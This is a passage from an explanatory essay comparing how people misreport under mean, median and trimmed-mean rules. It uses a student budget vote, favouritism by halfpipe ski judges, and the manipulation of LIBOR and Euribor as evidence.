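The questionnaire asked students whether they had voted for the split they really wanted and, if not, what that split was. Five of the 74 students voting under the mean rule (about 7 per cent) and six of the 66 voting under the median rule (about 9 per cent) admitted to misreporting. The true figures may be higher, since someone who wanted 90 and voted 100 may not think of that as misreporting.

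These are the six who voted under the median, with amounts in euros for the workshop:

| Wanted | Reported | Expected result | Other voters expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 100 | 75 | 10 |
| 70 | 85 | 60 | 8 |
| 30 | 1 | 40 | 14 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 | 3 |
| 26 | 17 | 66 | 9 |
| 78 | 62 | 61 | 11 |

The first three expected an even number of other voters, which would make the total odd, so no misreport could have helped them. They all exaggerated their preferences, reporting numbers farther from the result they expected. This is harmless if the forecast is right but can give them a worse result if it is wrong.

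The other three expected an even total, so they had some reason to think misreporting could help. The student who wanted 50 and reported 35 may have worked this out. With an even total, the result is the average of the two middle votes, so 35 is the right report for someone who wants 50 and thinks the median of the other votes will be 65. But Puppe and Rollmann couldn't tell whether this was her reason, because they didn't ask in the questionnaire what she thought the others would report.

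The student who wanted 26 voted 17, which exaggerated in the right direction, but that vote was unlikely to be one of the middle two if the result was going to be around 66. The student who wanted 78 voted 62, which was the wrong direction if the result was going to be about 61, because lowering the vote could only lower the result or leave it unchanged. This student may have preferred to be close to the winning number. One of the six explained that he didn't want the other votes to suppress his, but the paper doesn't say which ballot was his.

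Puppe and Rollmann give one other explanation, from a student who had assigned the workshop very little. The student expected few people to vote for the extremes and wrote (in translation), "My extreme position will give the garden supporters the necessary room". An extreme report would help them under the mean, but under the median a report of 1 helps them no more than a report of 30, as long as the result is above 30.

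The misreports under the mean made much more sense. Two students who wanted 85 and 80 expected lower results and reported 100. One who wanted 60 reported 80, and one who wanted 50 reported 0. The student who wanted 60 expected ten other voters and a final result of 60. If the result was 60 with a vote of 80, the other ten had to average 58, so an honest vote would have given 58.2. Puppe and Rollmann put the best reports for these last two students at 78 and 6, but their calculation leaves out one voter. With everyone included, the best reports are exactly the 80 and 0 that the students gave.

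The fifth student said an even split would be best for the community, but gave the workshop 80 because he would probably never use the garden. It is debatable whether he misreported his preference or had two different ideas of what he wanted.

Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but their behavior fits the pattern in the laboratory. Most people who exaggerate under the mean do so strategically, while many who misreport under the median gain nothing by it.

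### Influence and turnout

Puppe and Rollmann set out mainly to study turnout. They expected more students to vote under the mean rule, especially cautious students who want to be sure their vote has some effect.

Turnout was 29.0 per cent under the mean and 25.9 per cent under the median, or 4.9 and 4.4 voters per group. The difference isn't statistically significant. Given the sample size, the true effect of using the mean could be anything from a drop in turnout of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The voters' choices between hypothetical lotteries didn't suggest that the median had put off cautious people either. A club worried about turnout therefore has no good reason here to prefer the mean.

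The expectation about influence was also wrong for groups this small. Puppe and Rollmann measured each voter's influence by removing their vote and recalculating the result. On average, this changed the result by €4.48 under the mean and €7.90 under the median. In one median group, the votes were 85, 100 and 100, so the median was 100 and the workshop got everything. Removing the 85 changes nothing, but removing either 100 lowers the median to 92.5, so those two voters each had an influence of €7.50. Influence ranged from zero to €30 under the median and from €0.08 to €18.33 under the mean.

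The students didn't notice the difference and rated their influence similarly under both rules, on a six-step scale from none to decisive. By Puppe and Rollmann's classification, 81 per cent of voters under the mean and 64 per cent under the median overrated their influence, although these shares depend on how many euros count as a "very low" or "high" influence. The students expected nearly nine voters per group, about twice the actual number, which should have led them to expect less influence. Some rated their influence very high while predicting a result more than €30 from their own vote.

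People who judge their influence this loosely are unlikely to work out which number is best for them to report. Under the median, this error may even encourage honesty, since voters in the laboratory were most honest when they had the most influence.

On campus, 26 per cent of men gave all or nearly all the money to one project, compared with 9 per cent of women. Men also exaggerated more than women in Milan when votes were averaged. However, the campus difference may only mean that the men there felt more strongly about bicycles.

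### Ski judges and their compatriots

Professional judges have more practice than students and more to lose. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) studied halfpipe freestyle skiing, in which athletes perform tricks down a channel of snow. Each judge gives every run a whole-number score up to 100. Until 2018, a run's result was the mean of five judges' scores. From the 2018/19 season, the International Ski Federation used six judges, occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores before averaging.

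Each judge on a panel comes from a different country, and one is often a compatriot of the athlete. Krumer and colleagues used the other judges' scores for the same run to estimate the compatriot's honest score. If a French judge gives a French skier 82 and the rest of the panel average 81, the gap is one point. A single gap may be an honest difference of opinion, but if compatriots are consistently more generous, favouritism is the likely reason. The researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was in each season and compared the average gap before and after the rule changed, using 29,383 scores from World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2012 and 2024.

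Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges did. Afterwards, the gap was 0.125 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues take this as evidence that trimming makes judges more sincere.

However, the estimated fall of 0.240 points has a standard error of 0.168, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.57 points to a small rise. One figure can be significantly above zero and a later one not, even if nothing has changed between them.

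The more detailed results are mixed. The gap fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points in men's finals, but only from 0.477 to 0.468 in women's finals. Krumer and colleagues estimated a fall in all ten parts of the data they examined separately, but these parts overlap, and only the fall in men's finals was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With ten tests, one such result could well be due to chance.

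A simpler count supports their interpretation somewhat better. If judges had no favourites, a compatriot on a panel of five would give the highest score 20 per cent of the time. Before the change, compatriots did so about 28 per cent of the time. After the change, on panels of six, the expected share was 16.7 per cent, and compatriots gave the highest score 19.4 per cent of the time in men's competitions and 21.2 per cent in women's. The excess shrank for both, but in women's competitions it was still too large to put down to chance.

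The larger panel could have narrowed the gap even if no judge behaved differently. If the added judge always gave the same score as the compatriot, the average of the other judges would move closer to the compatriot's score and the gap would shrink by a fifth. Krumer and colleagues point out that this is the largest fall the extra judge could cause, and that the estimated fall was about two thirds. An extra judge who scored like the other four would not shrink the gap at all. The panel's size is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of only a fifth.

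The federation also introduced an automatic alert in the 2019/20 season, which warns the head judge when scores are unusually far apart. This might have discouraged favouritism too, but the spread of scores for a given run did not shrink afterwards.

### Why a dropped score might matter to a judge

As with the club's dues, exaggeration still works when the highest and lowest scores are dropped, so a judge who only wants a compatriot to win still has reason to give a very high score. Trimming also increases the effect of mild favouritism. With five judges and no trimming, an extra point from one judge raises the result by 0.2 points. With six judges and two scores dropped, it raises the result by 0.25 points if that judge's score stays among the four that count.

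Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges also care about their reputation. The official results now show the highest and lowest scores crossed out, so anyone can see which judges gave them. A judge who wants to look impartial therefore has a reason to stay within the range that counts, and the surest way to do so is to score the run on its merits. Judges who often give the highest or lowest score may also find it harder to get future appointments, although the federation does not directly penalize them.

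If this explanation is right, some of the benefit comes from publishing the crossed-out scores and would disappear if the federation announced only the average. The study can't separate the effect of publishing the scores from the effect of crossing them out, because both practices changed at once.

It also tests only a light trim that leaves four or five scores, so it is weak evidence about the median. A median wouldn't guarantee honest judging either. A judge who wants a compatriot to score as high as possible has a peak of 100 and can't do better than report 100. That doesn't help the organizer, who wants to know how good the run was. The median would limit the effect of the judge's 100, but it wouldn't give the judge a reason to write 82.

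The ski results are in the same direction as the modest effect of trimming on the most extreme voters in Cyprus. The reasons may be different, though, because the Cyprus voters were students who were anonymous and had no reputation to protect.

### How far one bank could move an interest rate

LIBOR was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Each day, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow, and the organizer published the trimmed mean. Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro, trimmed less than LIBOR, dropping the top and bottom 15 per cent. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on these rates, so banks could profit from moving them slightly. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for every basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of movement.

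Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, concluded that other ways of calculating the rates could make manipulation much less effective. An earlier version, *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (2012), describes the method in detail. For each day from January 2005 to June 2012, the researchers replaced the lowest submission with the highest and recalculated the rate.

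On 29 June 2012, the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel submitted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 per cent. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest submissions, was 4.004. If the lowest bank had submitted 4.03 instead, the trimmed mean would have been 4.012, a rise of 0.8 basis points. The same misreport would have raised the untrimmed mean by 1.9 basis points and the median by 1.0, from 4.00 to 4.01, so the median was slightly easier to move that day than the trimmed mean.

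Over the whole period, a single bank could move the median least. The average effects in basis points were:

| Rule | Banks misreporting | Australian dollar LIBOR | US dollar LIBOR | Euribor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.46 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Median | 1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 3 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
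| Median | 3 | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

At €68 million per basis point, one bank's average effect on the US dollar rate would have been worth about €30 million under the trimmed mean and €18 million under the median. The median reduces the incentive to misreport but still leaves a large one.

Panel size affected how far banks could move the rate at least as much as the rule did. At the end of the period, the three panels had 7, 18 and 43 banks, and one bank could move the smallest panel's rate several times as far as the largest's. On the smallest panel, the median was the easiest rule for three colluding banks to exploit, because three out of seven or eight is nearly a majority. Misreporting also had more effect when the banks' submissions differed more. Under the trimmed mean, three banks misreporting had an average effect on the US dollar rate of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15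 afterwards, when the financial crisis had driven the submissions further apart.

### What the old submissions cannot show

The recalculation keeps all the other submissions fixed, but banks made them under the trimmed mean and might have chosen different ones under another rule. Krumer and colleagues raise this objection to the untrimmed mean figures, because the researchers never observed banks operating without trimming. The objection applies equally to the median.

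There is good evidence that banks adapted to the rule. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) considers a bank that wants to move the rate but is more likely to be caught the further its submission is from its true cost. Such a bank should misreport only as far as the point where its submission would be dropped, because going further increases the risk without moving the rate. With sixteen banks and four submissions dropped at each end, the lower cut-off is the fourth-lowest submission among the other fifteen. Youle found that submissions bunched around these cut-offs more than similarities between the banks could plausibly explain.

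If the organizer had switched to the median, the cut-offs would have moved to the submissions nearest the middle. Banks might then have misreported less, which would have brought the submissions closer together and left each bank with less influence than the recalculation suggests. Or they might have colluded in larger groups. We can't determine from the old submissions which would have happened.

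Many banks also had a motive unrelated to the final rate. The organizer published every submission with the bank's name, and a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs appeared to be in trouble. Youle quotes a regulator's account of a discussion at Barclays in November 2007. The staff responsible thought 5.50 per cent was the right submission for one rate, but worried about the reaction if Barclays was 20 basis points above the other banks. They submitted 5.30, the same as another bank.

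Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, used a model of the banks' incentives to estimate what they would have submitted if they had been honest. By this estimate, banks systematically misreported between 2007 and 2010 mainly to look creditworthy. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the US dollar rate would have been at least 25 basis points higher on average than the published one if banks had submitted honestly.

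That is more than fifty times the average effect of a single bank in the recalculation, and neither the mean nor the median would have corrected it. If every bank understates its costs by 25 basis points, the median is also 25 basis points too low. The reverse may have happened in skiing. Concern for reputation draws people towards the rest of the panel, which improves the result if the others are honest and worsens it if they aren't.

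Hiding the banks' names would have removed this motive, but Youle warns that secrecy could encourage banks to misreport for trading profit, because they would be harder to catch. From April 2013, the organizer waited three months before publishing individual submissions.

These estimates depend on assumptions about costs that outsiders can't observe. Bonaldi found no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, yet the investigation into Barclays found that traders had been asking colleagues for favourable submissions since at least 2005. Occasional misreports of a basis point or so are probably too small for such a model to detect.

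Punishment seems to have stopped banks from manipulating their submissions, without any change to the voting rule. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, which covers submissions from 2001 to 2012, reports that signs of manipulation disappeared at all the banks after investigations began in 2010. Banks paid billions of dollars in fines, a kind of penalty that laboratory participants don't face for exaggerating.

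Until then, the banks had behaved more like the laboratory participants than like the students voting on the bike workshop. They had money at stake, voted every day and could see how the others had voted, and they learned to exploit the rule. Strategic voting may therefore depend more on whether voters have something to gain and the practice to get it than on where the vote takes place. A club voting on its dues falls in between, since its members pay the fee themselves but vote only once a year. None of these studies observed people with large sums at stake voting under an ordinary median, so laboratory experiments are still the best guide to how such people would vote.
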